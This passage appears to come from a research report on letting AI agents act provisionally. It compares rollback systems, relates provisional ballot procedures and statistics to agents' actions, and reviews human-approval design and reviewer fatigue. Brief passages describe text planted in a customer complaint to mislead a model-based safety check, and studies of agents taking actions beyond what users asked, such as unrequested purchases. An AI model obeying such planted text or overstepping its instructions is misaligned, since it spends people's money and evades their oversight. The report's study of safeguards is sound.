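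RAC is closer to the shop's situation because it deals with ordinary business tools. It logs every tool call before running it. If a call fails, RAC retries when the fault looks temporary, then prompts a model for an alternative tool. If that fails too, it undoes everything the agent has done and adds a summary to the text the agent reads next. The summary lets the agent avoid, for example, charging a change fee for a changed booking that no longer exists.

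Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and a plain agent, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. On five scheduling problems whose descriptions mentioned what might go wrong, the plain agent succeeded every time, so a recovery system could add little. They then wrote three problems with failures that the descriptions did not mention, and ran each three times.

| Problem | Plain agent | Plain agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
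|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Machines break down permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings always fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The flight problem is the best test of a saga, because the agent has to cancel two successful bookings. RAC did best, but its results list 15 compensating actions where each run needed only two. With real airlines, each unnecessary booking and cancellation could cost a fee. With the stronger model GPT-5.4, every system, including RAC, failed all three runs of this problem, while the plain agent solved the permanent breakdowns in all three runs without help. With so few runs, it is hard to say how much of RAC's advantage would remain with current models.

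SagaLLM's results also need caution because its published code did not run, and Perera and colleagues repaired it themselves after getting no reply from its creators. In one extra test without limits, the repaired version got stuck replanning, using five million tokens and carrying out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before giving up. In a simulation this wastes only computing time, but a harness that can reverse real payments should cap the number of reversals per task.

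Chang and Geng tested planning by asking four models to revise a schedule for getting friends to a wedding after an accident tripled travel times near the airport. DeepSeek R1 sent the driver to the airport just after 1:00, although he had already arrived there at 12:40 under the original schedule. This is good evidence that an agent needs a permanent log of what has already happened. The tests provide little evidence about compensation, because the agents were rearranging a timetable and had no real bookings to cancel.

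Nobody seems to have tested any of these systems with a rejection that comes after the task has finished. Evidence from real use is also scarce. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of reliability research, lists rollback of agents' actions among recommended practices, but found that the evidence for these practices came mainly from code repositories and test environments. It found only one study of agent applications in production.

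### Should a model or declared code choose the compensating action?

SagaLLM leaves much of this choice to a language model. According to Perera and colleagues, a model writes the code that carries out the plan, picks the compensating action for each tool and decides which values to pass to it. This lets SagaLLM handle tasks that nobody prepared for, much as GoEx has a model write a reverse call when its table has no entry. But the model may invent an action or cancel the wrong booking while trying to recover from an earlier failure.

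In STRATUS, by contrast, the undo agent works through the stack mechanically, without calling a model. The repair agent may use only actions that have an undo. The software refuses any other action or replaces it with one that can be undone, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. The researchers are exploring whether a model could choose to undo only some of the steps.

RAC falls between them. It looks first for pairs the developer declared, then for a label the tool's maker added under the MCP standard, and uses a model only if it finds neither. The label names another tool on the same server, so the label on "book flight" might name "cancel flight". RAC also has to find the right input, such as the confirmation number the airline returned, and uses a model for this too if nobody has declared where to look.

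The tests by Perera and colleagues don't establish their claim that declared pairs are more robust. In most of the tests, a model chose the pairs. When the researchers declared the pairs by hand for the two machine problems, RAC succeeded in all three runs of each, as it had with the model's choices. However, the tools in these tests had obvious partners, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", so a model was unlikely to pair them wrongly.

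A label that names one reversing tool isn't enough for a refund, because the way to reverse it changes once Stripe's cancellation window closes and then includes waiting for the customer's answer. A model might suggest charging the card immediately, which is plausible but wrong. The developer should therefore write down the procedure before the agent can issue refunds, and the harness should copy it into each refund's record. The manager needs to know what will happen before clicking "reject", and by Wednesday the model that handled the complaint may have been replaced.

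A model is still useful for writing corrections to customers. Declared code can't do this well, because the right wording depends on what the first email promised. A model can also propose compensating actions for new tools, which a developer can then test and declare.

The systems differ most over what to do when no compensating action is known. RAC treats the tool as having had no side effects. Perera and colleagues call this a simplification and defend it with the example of a print command, since an agent that stopped whenever it couldn't "unprint" something would hardly get any work done. But RAC would handle the email to the customer the same way, so it could undo the refund and the order change and then treat the task as clean while the customer still had a written promise of $180.

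Tallam's design avoids this by sorting actions in advance into compensable, partly compensable and non-compensable, and requiring explicit permission for the last group. A shop can do the same with Waghmare and Sufi's classes, letting the agent print without permission (R0) but holding the email for approval (R4).

All three systems have trouble when a person wants to keep some actions and reverse others. RAC undoes everything, on the reasoning that saving part of the work is unlikely to succeed once retries and alternative tools have failed. STRATUS also returns to the state before the attempt. SagaLLM comes closest to supporting a partial reversal, because it keeps a graph of which steps depend on which and under what condition. If the hotel in Cologne cancels, SagaLLM can use the graph to replan only the affected part of the trip. A manager who wants to keep the corrected delivery address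 but reverse the refund needs that kind of graph and a way to change the amount.

### How far transaction guarantees carry over

Databases traditionally guarantee four properties of a transaction, known as ACID: atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) restates each of them for agents. The last column below applies the restated properties to a refund that the agent sends immediately.

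| Guarantee | In a database | Restated for agents | The immediate refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomicity | All steps take effect or none do | Effects become visible only after all required checks succeed; otherwise the system undoes or compensates for those it can recover | The customer sees the money before the manager has checked anything |
| Consistency | The data always obeys its rules | The agent may work differently each time, but the result must meet the task's conditions and fit the evidence | The refund can obey every rule in the database and still be for the wrong lamp |
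| Isolation | Simultaneous transactions don't disturb each other | Agents may share information, but only in ways that a declared policy allows | Staff may act on the refund unless the shop marks it as pending |
| Durability | Finished work survives a crash | Results, evidence and recovery information survive, whatever happens to the model's context | The shop can achieve this with a good record |

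Acting first weakens atomicity the most. Even the restated version requires undoing only recoverable effects, which excludes the email. It also requires keeping effects invisible until the checks succeed. That means holding them back, which an agent that acts at once doesn't do.

Consistency depends on who or what does the checking. Sun and colleagues built a data analysis agent that checks its own work partly through the model's confidence, which is the probability the model assigns to the text it has written. The software measures this confidence with and without the evidence the agent has gathered. If the evidence makes little difference, the agent probably didn't base its answer on it, and the software may make it try again. A shop could use a similar check to catch an agent that would have approved the refund without looking at the photograph, but the manager would still have to decide,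 because the check would not catch an agent that misread the photograph.

The researchers' agent scored 10.6% better on standard data-analysis tasks than the best existing agents they tested, including Claude Code, though they call the results preliminary. The agent worked in a private workspace, where the software could leave a failed attempt out of the permanent record. The gain therefore supports checking work before releasing it, but doesn't measure how well an agent can repair effects that customers have already seen.

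Isolation is difficult for every system in this group. Sun and colleagues point out that agents can interfere with each other through shared data, memory, prompts and spending limits. They add that nobody can list the conflicts in advance, because agents find new resources as they work. STRATUS avoids the problem by letting only one agent make changes at a time. That is practical for a repair lasting minutes, but a shop can't stop all other work on an order for two days. Tallam recommends letting everyone proceed and checking for conflicts afterwards, but doesn't work out the details for agents. For the lamp order, this means restoring the old status only if nobody has changed it since the agent did, and otherwise showing the manager both values.

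## How provisional ballots are decided, and what the counts show

Compensating actions address effects that have already occurred. American election officials instead hold each doubtful ballot, investigate the voter's eligibility, and count the ballot only if it passes. They handled more than 1.7 million ballots this way in the 2024 general election and published the outcomes. Provisional voting has a long public record of people deciding whether held actions should take effect, which agent systems still lack.

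### From the polling place to the count

Congress required provisional voting in the Help America Vote Act of 2002, after the troubled election of 2000. As Cooper (2026), in *About Those Provisional Ballots*, explains, people who believed they were eligible could now vote pending verification, where officials might once have turned them away. The federal rules are in *Title 52* of the U.S. Code, and each state adds its own. The usual sequence is:

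1. A voter claims to be registered and eligible, but the name is not on the polling place's list, or an official says the voter is ineligible.
2. An official offers a provisional ballot, and the voter signs a statement that they are registered in that jurisdiction and eligible to vote.
3. The voter marks the ballot and, in North Carolina for example, seals it in a special envelope. Officials keep it apart from ordinary ballots.
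4. Polling place staff send the ballot or the voter's details to an election office, which must check them promptly.
5. If the voter is eligible under state law, officials count the ballot in full or in part. Otherwise they reject it.
6. The voter can use a free telephone line or website to find out whether the ballot counted and, if it did not, why.

Officials can count part of a provisional ballot because one ballot covers many contests. Under the rule described by the North Carolina State Board of Elections (2020), they count only the votes in contests for which the voter is eligible. If a person votes in the wrong district, for example, their vote for governor might count but not their vote for that district's representative.

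The ballot is a held effect only while it stays in its envelope. The voter's details are on the envelope, so once staff take the ballot out and mix it with others, nobody can tell which one to remove. At the Franklin County Board of Elections' *Regular Meeting* (2024) in Ohio, a supervisor said "We have no way to get that back" about ballots that early voters had already scanned.

Because of this, polling place staff must give a provisional ballot to anyone who, according to county records, has voted early or requested a mail ballot. When two ballots arrive from one voter, officials reject the one they are still holding. Similarly, a shop with two refunds for the same lamp, one paid and one queued, should discard the queued one.

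Federal law also requires people who vote late because a court has extended polling hours to vote provisionally, and officials must store their ballots separately from other provisional ballots. If a higher court then overturns the extension, officials can find the whole group at once. A harness could group held effects the same way, for instance by keeping together all refunds that depend on a disputed clause in the returns policy.

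### How one county decided 1,720 ballots

Franklin County received 1,720 provisional ballots in the primary election of March 19, 2024. Bipartisan teams checked them, and on April 1 the staff asked the county's four-member board to count 1,405 and reject 304, each for a listed reason. The staff left the other 11 for the board to decide.

| Ground for rejection | Ballots |
|---|---|
| Not registered in Ohio | 175 |
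| No valid photo ID by the deadline | 88 |
| Voted in the wrong precinct and at the wrong location | 11 |
| Already voted | 10 |
| Date of birth left blank | 10 |
| No valid address in the county | 6 |
| Empty envelope | 3 |
| No printed name | 1 |

A team searched the county and state registers three times each for a voter. If it recommended rejection, a second team repeated the searches, so at least four people had looked at the case. The second check protects voters from mistaken rejections. A shop might double-check approved refunds instead, because it can pay a wrongly rejected refund later but may never recover a wrongly approved one.

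The board approved all 1,405 ballots in one vote, without asking any questions, at a meeting that lasted about half an hour. Its members relied on staff rather than examining the envelopes themselves. For each ballot, staff had checked that the voter was registered in time, had cast no other ballot, and had supplied a name, date of birth, address, signature and photo ID. Deciding in a batch is reasonable when someone has already done that work on every case, so it would be reckless to approve an agent's actions this way if the only earlier check were the agent's own summary.

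A second vote then authorised staff to open the envelopes. Ratification and settlement were separate steps, and the board could have stopped between them. A harness could easily copy that pause by showing the manager the total value of a batch of approved refunds before releasing the money.

The 11 remaining ballots had a wrong date of birth. Three voters had written the date on which they voted, and eight had the day or month wrong. Under Ohio law the board must normally reject such a ballot, but it may count the vote if at least three members find that the voter met every other requirement. If the voter left the date blank, the board must reject the ballot. Listed grounds make decisions quick and consistent, but they can also produce odd results in unusual cases, since a voter who writes the current date gives officials no more information about their birthday than one who leaves it blank.

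Voters without photo ID had four days after the election to bring it to the board's office, and 19 of 107 (18%) did so. Another 16 came in with ID they had already shown at the polls. The written notice gave every provisional voter the deadline and a telephone number, but those 16 were evidently unsure whether they still had to do anything. A notice about a held refund should tell the customer whether the shop needs something from them.

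### The national figures for 2024

The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Election Administration and Voting Survey 2024 Comprehensive Report* (2025) lists 1,736,209 provisional ballots cast in the states and territories that reported a total. Officials counted 73.8% of them in full or in part, rejected 25.1%, and recorded another outcome for 3%.

These shares add up to 101.9% because the Commission calculates each one separately, leaving out any state that lacks the data for it. Suppose state A decides 100 ballots, counts 70, rejects 30 and does not track other outcomes. State B also decides 100, counts 80, rejects 10 and records 10 as something else. Across both states, officials counted 75% and rejected 20%. Only state B has data on other outcomes, so that share is 10% and the total is 105%.

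The reasons for casting a provisional ballot overlap in the same way.

| Reason for casting a provisional ballot | Share |
|---|---|
| Name not on the list of eligible voters | 40.2% |
| Voter registered on the day they voted | 26.2% |
| Name or address out of date | 14.3% |
| Voter had been sent a mail ballot and did not hand it in | 14.3% |
| Voter lived in another precinct | 6.3% |
| No proper identification | 2.7% |

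Challenges by election officials led to only 0.6% of provisional ballots, and challenges by anyone else to 0.1%. Most provisional ballots were cast because a record was missing or out of date.

More than half of the rejected ballots (52.2%) were cast by people who were not registered in the state. Another 14.2% were cast by people registered in a different jurisdiction in the state. States listed the reason for 16.3% as "other", which the Commission thinks may reflect the many ways states use provisional ballots beyond what federal law requires.

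Same-day registration is the clearest example. Ten states told the Commission that they routinely give provisional ballots to people who register and vote on the same day. Many of these voters have done nothing unusual, and officials hold their ballots only until they have processed the registrations. A national count rate combines their ballots with those from people whose eligibility is in serious doubt.

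States also differ greatly in how often they use provisional ballots. Maryland counted 145,763, equal to 4.8% of its voters, while Michigan, with nearly twice as many voters, counted ten. Nationally, provisional ballots made up 0.9% of all ballots counted in 2024, up from 0.5% in 2022 and 0.8% in 2020. The shares of provisional ballots counted and rejected did not change significantly over those three elections.

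The published numbers are easy to misread. Ballotpedia's *Provisional ballot laws by state* lists 1,290,670 provisional ballots as cast in 2024, but the Commission's tables give that as the number counted. The first version of the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Blocked from the Ballot Box* (2026) listed a group of provisional ballots in Wayne County, Michigan, as rejected, and was later corrected. Officials had counted those ballots, which came from voters who had no ID but had signed a statement of identity.

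The Congressional Research Service's *The Election Administration and Voting Survey (EAVS)* (2025) warns that some local data may be incomplete or wrong, and that differences in law and record-keeping make states harder to compare. The Commission's list of corrections, *Errata Note* (2026), does not change the figures for provisional ballots.

### Mail ballots that voters can correct

In 2024, 43 states and territories let voters fix a faulty mail ballot, a process called curing. For example, an election worker who notices that a signature is missing sets the ballot aside, and the voter can supply the signature before a deadline.

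The states that kept figures set aside 585,457 mail ballots, about 1.5% of those returned. Voters corrected 317,191 of them, and officials rejected 270,753. (These add up to slightly more than the total because not every state reported all three numbers.) The share that voters corrected ranged from 21.4% in the District of Columbia to 94.8% in Maryland.

So a little over half of these ballots counted because officials asked the voter before making a final decision. That is well above the 18% of voters in Franklin County who came back with photo ID, but the two groups had different problems. A voter who forgot to sign can still do so, while one without valid ID may have nothing to bring. Asking for more evidence helps when the evidence exists and the person can easily provide it, as when a customer whose lamp really is broken has attached the wrong photograph.

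### How rules and workload change the result

All Voting is Local, a group that campaigns for wider access to voting, used state data to calculate that Ohio rejected 15.8% of its provisional ballots in 2020 and 24.6% in 2024. Other figures give about the same rates. *Too Many Ballots of Last Resort* (Gall and Stout, 2021), an earlier report for the same group, lists 154,675 provisional ballots cast in 2020, and the 24,369 rejections are 15.8% of that. For 2024, the Commission lists 104,848 counted in Ohio. Adding the 34,364 rejections gives 139,212 decided, of which 24.7% were rejected.

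The rejection rate depends on the denominator. WYSU (2023), a public radio station, reported 18.7% for November 2020, which is the result of dividing the number of rejected ballots by the number counted instead of the number cast. Anyone who publishes a rejection rate for an agent should also state the two numbers used to calculate it.

All Voting is Local blames much of the rise on a law that took effect in 2023, which narrowed the accepted forms of ID and left voters only four days to bring one in. Rejections for lack of ID rose from roughly 1,200 in 2020 to 7,053 in 2024. In a news story that the Ohio Chamber of Commerce (2025) republished, the head of the state's association of election officials also attributed the record number of ID rejections directly to the law. He said that voters very rarely return with ID because they did not have it in the first place.

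That large effect explains less than half of the change in the rejection rate. Excluding every ballot rejected for lack of ID, the rate still rose from about 15% to about 21%. Rejections because the voter was not registered increased by more than 5,000. All Voting is Local points to the removal of about 155,000 names from the voter rolls before the election, but its figures do not show how many of the rejected voters had been removed.

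The number of ballots that passed also fell, from about 130,300 to 104,848. If it had stayed the same, the 34,364 rejections would have meant a rejection rate of about 21% instead of 25%. Similarly, if a shop's harness begins to clear simple refunds automatically, the manager will reject a larger share of the rest, even though the agent is making no more mistakes than before.

Whether officials count a ballot in part or reject it entirely can matter even more. In San Francisco's election of June 2, 2026, officials counted 4,206 provisional ballots in full and 2,115 in part, and rejected 228, or 3.5%, according to the city's *Provisional Ballot Status Report* (2026). The partly counted ballots came from people who had voted in some contests outside their own precinct. In Franklin County, officials rejected the entire ballots of 11 people who voted in the wrong precinct and at the wrong location.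 If San Francisco had rejected all its partly counted ballots, its rejection rate would have been at most 35.8%, since some of those voters might have gone to the right place under a stricter rule.

The city's rate also changes with the type of election. Its *Provisional Ballot Status Report* (2025) for a statewide special election lists 6,492 ballots counted in full and 550 rejected. None were counted in part, probably because every precinct had the same contests.

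Workload is harder to measure. Franklin County's 18 teams took a day and a half to process 1,026 ballots from election day, or about 38 per team per day. Virginia, which uses provisional ballots for same-day registration, counted 111,390 in 2024. At Franklin's pace, these would take about 2,900 team-days, or 22 for each of the state's 133 counties and cities. Same-day registrations may be quicker or slower to check, so this is only a rough indication of scale. A state takes on this extra work when it sends a routine group of voters through a procedure designed for doubtful cases, and a shop that holds every refund makes a similar choice.

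### The first results from November 2026

National figures for the November 3, 2026 election are not yet available. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *2026 Policy Survey* (2026) confirms that states will again report totals, outcomes and reasons. The Commission published its last results nearly eight months after the election they covered, so the next ones are unlikely before mid-2027.

Some states and counties have been quicker. North Carolina's election board published the number of provisional ballots cast in each county two days after the vote (*State Board Releases Number of Provisional Ballots Cast by County, Voting Method*, 2026). Officials there had until November 10 to decide which would count (Hausmann, *Tight North Carolina congressional races could hinge on a handful of provisional ballots*, 2026). On the same day, Lancaster County, Nebraska, still had nearly 3,000 under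 review (Stanton, *Nearly 3,000 Provisional Ballots Still Under Review in Lancaster County*, 2026).

Two small counties have reported final decisions on provisional ballots. Ellis County, Kansas, accepted 129 and rejected 51 (Zweygardt, 2026, *Ellis County approves 129 provisional ballots, rejects 51*). Of the rejected ballots, 48 came from people who were not registered in the county and three from voters who did not provide valid ID in time. Most of the accepted ballots came from voters who had moved within the county without updating their address. Bulloch County, Georgia, accepted 22 and rejected 13 (Statesboro Herald, 2026, *Bulloch Election Board accepts majority of provisional ballots, certifies election*).

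| Place and election | Provisional ballots | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, June 2026 | 6,549 | 3.5% |
| San Francisco, November 2025 | 7,042 | 7.8% |
| Franklin County, Ohio, March 2024 | 1,720 | 17.7%, with 11 ballots left to the board |
| Ellis County, Kansas, November 2026 | 180 | 28.3% |
| Bulloch County, Georgia, November 2026 | 35 | 37.1% |

The places have different laws, voters and reasons for handing out provisional ballots, and in Bulloch County three more acceptances would have moved the rate by about nine percentage points. The rates therefore shouldn't be read as a ranking of how careful or generous the officials were. Testing whether two counties treat similar cases alike would require giving both the same envelopes.

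The Morning Journal's *Two residents challenge rejected provisional ballots* (2026) reports that two people in Columbiana County, Ohio, went to a board meeting to ask why their votes would not count. Officials had rejected both ballots as ineligible. One of the voters said he had shown a valid licence and thought he had done everything required. Proof of identity does not establish that someone is registered, but a voter who hears only "ineligible" may not know whether the problem was identification or registration.

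### What a harness can borrow

The envelope keeps the information needed to decide on a ballot separate from the ballot itself. The shop's queue of held refunds can work the same way, as long as no automatic process can release the refunds along with ordinary payments.

A shop can also list its grounds for rejection before the first case arrives. For a refund, these might be that the order doesn't exist, the photograph shows another product, the shop has already paid, or the claim came too late. The manager then picks a ground for each rejection, which makes it easier to treat similar cases alike and to count what goes wrong. The list needs updating when cases don't fit it. In Ellis County, the voting software had no suitable category for eight ballots, so staff recorded them as clerical errors. Four of those voters should have received ordinary ballots, and the other four had never received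 the mail ballots sent to them, so the label combined two problems with different remedies.

Elections also show the value of a fixed deadline, although a shop has to choose its own and decide what happens when it passes. Partial decisions are easy to apply to an agent's actions as long as the action has separable parts. San Francisco can count one contest on a provisional ballot and ignore another, and a manager can allow $60 of a $180 refund, but it is seldom useful to approve only part of a confirmation email.

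Everyone affected should be able to learn the outcome and the reason. In Utah, Carbon County's *Provisional Ballots Counted and Not Counted* (2025) lists each ballot by envelope number, with a short reason such as "Proof of Address" beside those not counted. The list names nobody, but voters who know their envelope number can look up their result. A shop could give each customer a case number and the reason for its decision, and use the same records to check whether its managers apply those reasons consistently.

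The information collected with a rejected ballot can prevent another rejection. Franklin County uses the details on every provisional envelope to register the voter or update an address, and writes to people whose forms were incomplete. A developer can likewise learn from a rejected refund that the agent needs clearer product photographs or a better instruction.

Ohio now tries to resolve some doubts before anyone votes. Under the Ohio Secretary of State's *Directive 2026-02* (2026), election offices flag certain voters who must vote provisionally. The office must refuse any mail ballot application from these voters (military and overseas voters are exempt) and send a notice that explains the problem and how to fix it. The equivalent for an agent would be to find and repair orders with missing or conflicting data before any customer complains.

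### Where the comparison breaks down

The 73.8% count rate is the share of doubtful ballots that officials accepted under their state's rules. It does not measure accuracy, because nobody has an independent list of the ballots they should have accepted. In Ellis County, four of the accepted ballots were provisional only because of mistakes at the polling place. In Franklin County, the 88 rejections over ID may all have been correct under Ohio law and still have kept eligible citizens' votes from being counted. To measure an error rate, a second group of people would have to decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the first decisions.

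For the same reason, the figure can't predict how many of an agent's actions a manager will ratify. Voters cast provisional ballots because of a specific doubt or because their state uses them for registration. An agent's harness might hold every refund, only those over $100, or only those a model flags as suspicious, and for the same agent, each rule would produce a different ratification rate.

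Election officials also have an easier question to answer than the manager. They decide whether a person may vote, not whether the vote was a good one, mostly by comparing a few details with a register. The manager has to judge the action itself, and no register or list of grounds will settle whether a photograph of a broken lamp is genuine.

Timing is the other large difference between provisional ballots and an agent's provisional actions. Counting a ballot ten days late produces the same total as counting it on election night, because votes can be added in any order and no one else's ballot depends on it. But a customer who waits ten days for a refund goes without the money, and the agent may have done other work in the meantime that depends on the refund.

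In an election, only the final result depends on the held ballots, and they usually don't change it. In Ellis County, the provisional ballots altered no outcome. But All Voting is Local notes that Marion County in Ohio had a contest decided by a single vote in 2024, while officials there rejected 343 provisional ballots. The group goes too far in concluding that the rejections very likely affected every such close race, since most rejected voters statewide were unregistered and some may have lived outside the district concerned. Still, when the margin is one vote, a single wrong decision could matter. Officials therefore certify the result only after they have decided on the provisional ballots. An agent that works through a chain of tasks has no comparable final step unless its developer builds one.

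## Organising the human decision: who decides, by when, and what happens if nobody does

Election law sets out who decides on a provisional ballot, on what grounds and by what date. A company that lets its agents act provisionally has to make these choices itself. One manager could deal with the broken lamp, but if the shop grows until its agents take 2,000 actions a day, it has to choose which actions a person reviews and employ enough people to decide on them while they can still be reversed.

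### Which actions reach a person

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sorts agents' actions into three tiers in its advice for companies that build agents on its services, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. "Autonomous" actions are low-risk and reversible, and run without notice or approval. "Notify" actions carry medium risk and go ahead, and an operator is notified. "Approve" actions are high-risk or irreversible and wait for a person's approval. Under this scheme, the shop's agent could change an order's status by itself, issue a $10 voucher and notify the manager, and propose refunds and emails for approval.

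AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lets an agent read data freely but requires one reviewer for even a low-risk change, and stricter approval for payments, deletions and outside messages. The order status change would therefore have to wait under this guide, though it would happen at once under the other Amazon guide. The other guide suits provisional actions better, since a shop that has saved the old status gains little by making anyone wait. But its "notify" tier doesn't require the operator to respond to a notice, so the action may never get a decision. The shop should ask for an answer to each notice by a set deadline.

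AWS wants fixed rules to do the sorting. A language model that reads the same material as the agent could be misled, for example by a customer who writes in a complaint that the request is low-risk. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a different approach to this problem in its coding agent, Claude Code. A language model checks the riskier actions, but it sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software strips out the files and web pages the agent has read, and the agent's own explanations, so text planted there can't influence the check directly.

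A reviewer can also approve a type of action once and let later actions of that type through. AWS accepts this for routine work if each permission covers a specific command, resource or pattern of values, and advises against blanket permissions. But according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had a rule that allowed any command, and another 43% had rules almost as broad.

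Asking people to set the rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a scripted, simulated day. Sessions lasted about 11 minutes on average. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action. For the second group, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the user. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money.

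The first group blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions, the second 53.9% and the third only about 40%. People in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. It isn't clear why they were so lenient, and Yan recruited part of this group later, without random assignment. But an "ask" rule leaves the decision for later, when the person may be busy.

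### How much reviewers miss

The shop could instead show a person everything. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most prompts concern harmless commands.

To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced the text of one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check that uses a language model blocked 89% of the same commands.

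The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a manager responsible for the shop's money. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers from the start. Even so, a catch rate this low for obviously dangerous commands suggests that people would miss subtler mistakes too. Anthropic published the results while making the automatic check the default. Its earlier test was less favourable to the check, which missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic doesn't recommend the check as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

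If reviewers tire, showing them more actions can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with a reviewer whose reliability after ℓ reviews is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)).

In Turan's model, a reviewer can do *C* reviews before tiring, and each further review lowers their reliability by two percentage points until it reaches 20%. With *C* = 50, a reviewer who saw all 125 test actions let 39% of the dangerous ones through. Under the best policy, the reviewer saw 72% of the actions, and 22% of the dangerous ones got through. Turan points out that this follows from the assumed fatigue and isn't a finding about real people. In Yan's experiment, people who saw 18 prompts blocked slightly more than those who saw ten, but 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone.

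Fatigue is separate from automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated results and discount evidence against them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength of this bias varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured it in 560 assessments of tissue samples by medical experts. After seeing the AI's advice, the experts changed their judgement from one side of a clinical threshold to the other in 67 cases. They corrected an error in 29 of these and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure didn't make such mistakes more common, but it appeared to make them larger.

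People also reject proposals they should approve. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared US Military Academy participants with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. A manager might refuse an honest customer's refund because a program proposed it. The shop should therefore check a sample of rejections as well as approvals.

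### What the reviewer sees

Poor information makes these problems worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested how much better prompts help. Its volunteers made 960 decisions using four interfaces.

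| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact values in the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

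Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Rearranging them may also have helped, but the 95% range for the estimated gain of 7.9 percentage points includes no effect. The best interface took users twice as long as the short description, and they still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

AWS recommends that each request include a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of the agent's actions. The reasoning probably shouldn't come first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by pointing to the agent's "reasonable" process. Of the three displays they compared, people found the fewest errors with a flowchart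 of that process and the most with a summary of the task's requirements. Some of the practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped the agent's reasoning because it was long or took too much attention.

For the lamp, the screen could show the customer's photograph beside the shop's picture of the product and ask the manager whether they match. The manager would answer that question, which is the one that matters, before seeing the agent's explanation and its mistaken answer. Nobody has tested this arrangement for refunds.

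The reviewer should know the subject well. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 16.7%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. There were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, but a shop should still probably choose a reviewer who knows lamps over one who knows agents.

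### The standard for ratifying an action

Two careful reviewers may still disagree because they are answering different questions. Yan separates whether the task called for an action from whether the user would have liked the agent to take it. A generous manager and a strict one could reach opposite decisions about the same lamp. The shop should write down a question for reviewers to answer for each type of action, such as "Does our returns policy allow this refund on the facts we now have?"

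The law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others, has long included rules on approval after the event. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of US agency law, defines ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". The act then counts as if the principal, the person who ratifies it, had authorised it from the start. Chapter 4 of the Restatement limits when ratification works.

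To ratify an action, the principal must know the material facts. A model instruction for US juries, the Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with full knowledge of the relevant events. The consent must also identify what the principal is approving, so an open-ended approval isn't enough. A manager who clicks "approve all" on 60 refunds without opening a photograph would fall well short of these requirements.

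Ratification can also come too late. Under the Restatement, a principal can no longer bind the other party by ratifying once that party has withdrawn, or once circumstances have changed so much that binding it would be unfair. The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of international rules for contracts (text in Unilex's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues*), let the other party give the principal a reasonable period in which to ratify, after which ratification is no longer possible. If the other party didn't know that the agent lacked authority, it can also refuse to be bound at any time before ratification.

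A principal also cannot ratify only the favourable parts of a transaction. Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification* quotes a California court decision under which a principal cannot "split an agency transaction" in this way. If the agent offered $180 in return for the broken lamp, the shop couldn't keep the lamp and refuse to pay the $180. It could reverse the refund and keep an unrelated correction to the delivery address, because those are separate actions. Approving $60 instead of $180 is closer to a new offer, which the customer may turn down.

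These rules carry over well to a harness, which should show the manager the facts before it accepts an approval, check whether they have changed, and make the manager decide on linked effects together. The legal analogy ends there, because the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act for another, and a program can't agree to anything. Ratification also matters most when an agent acted without authority. The shop gave its software permission to issue refunds, so a customer may be able to hold the shop to the emailed promise even if the manager later clicks "reject" and the shop's records change.

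### How many reviewers a deadline requires

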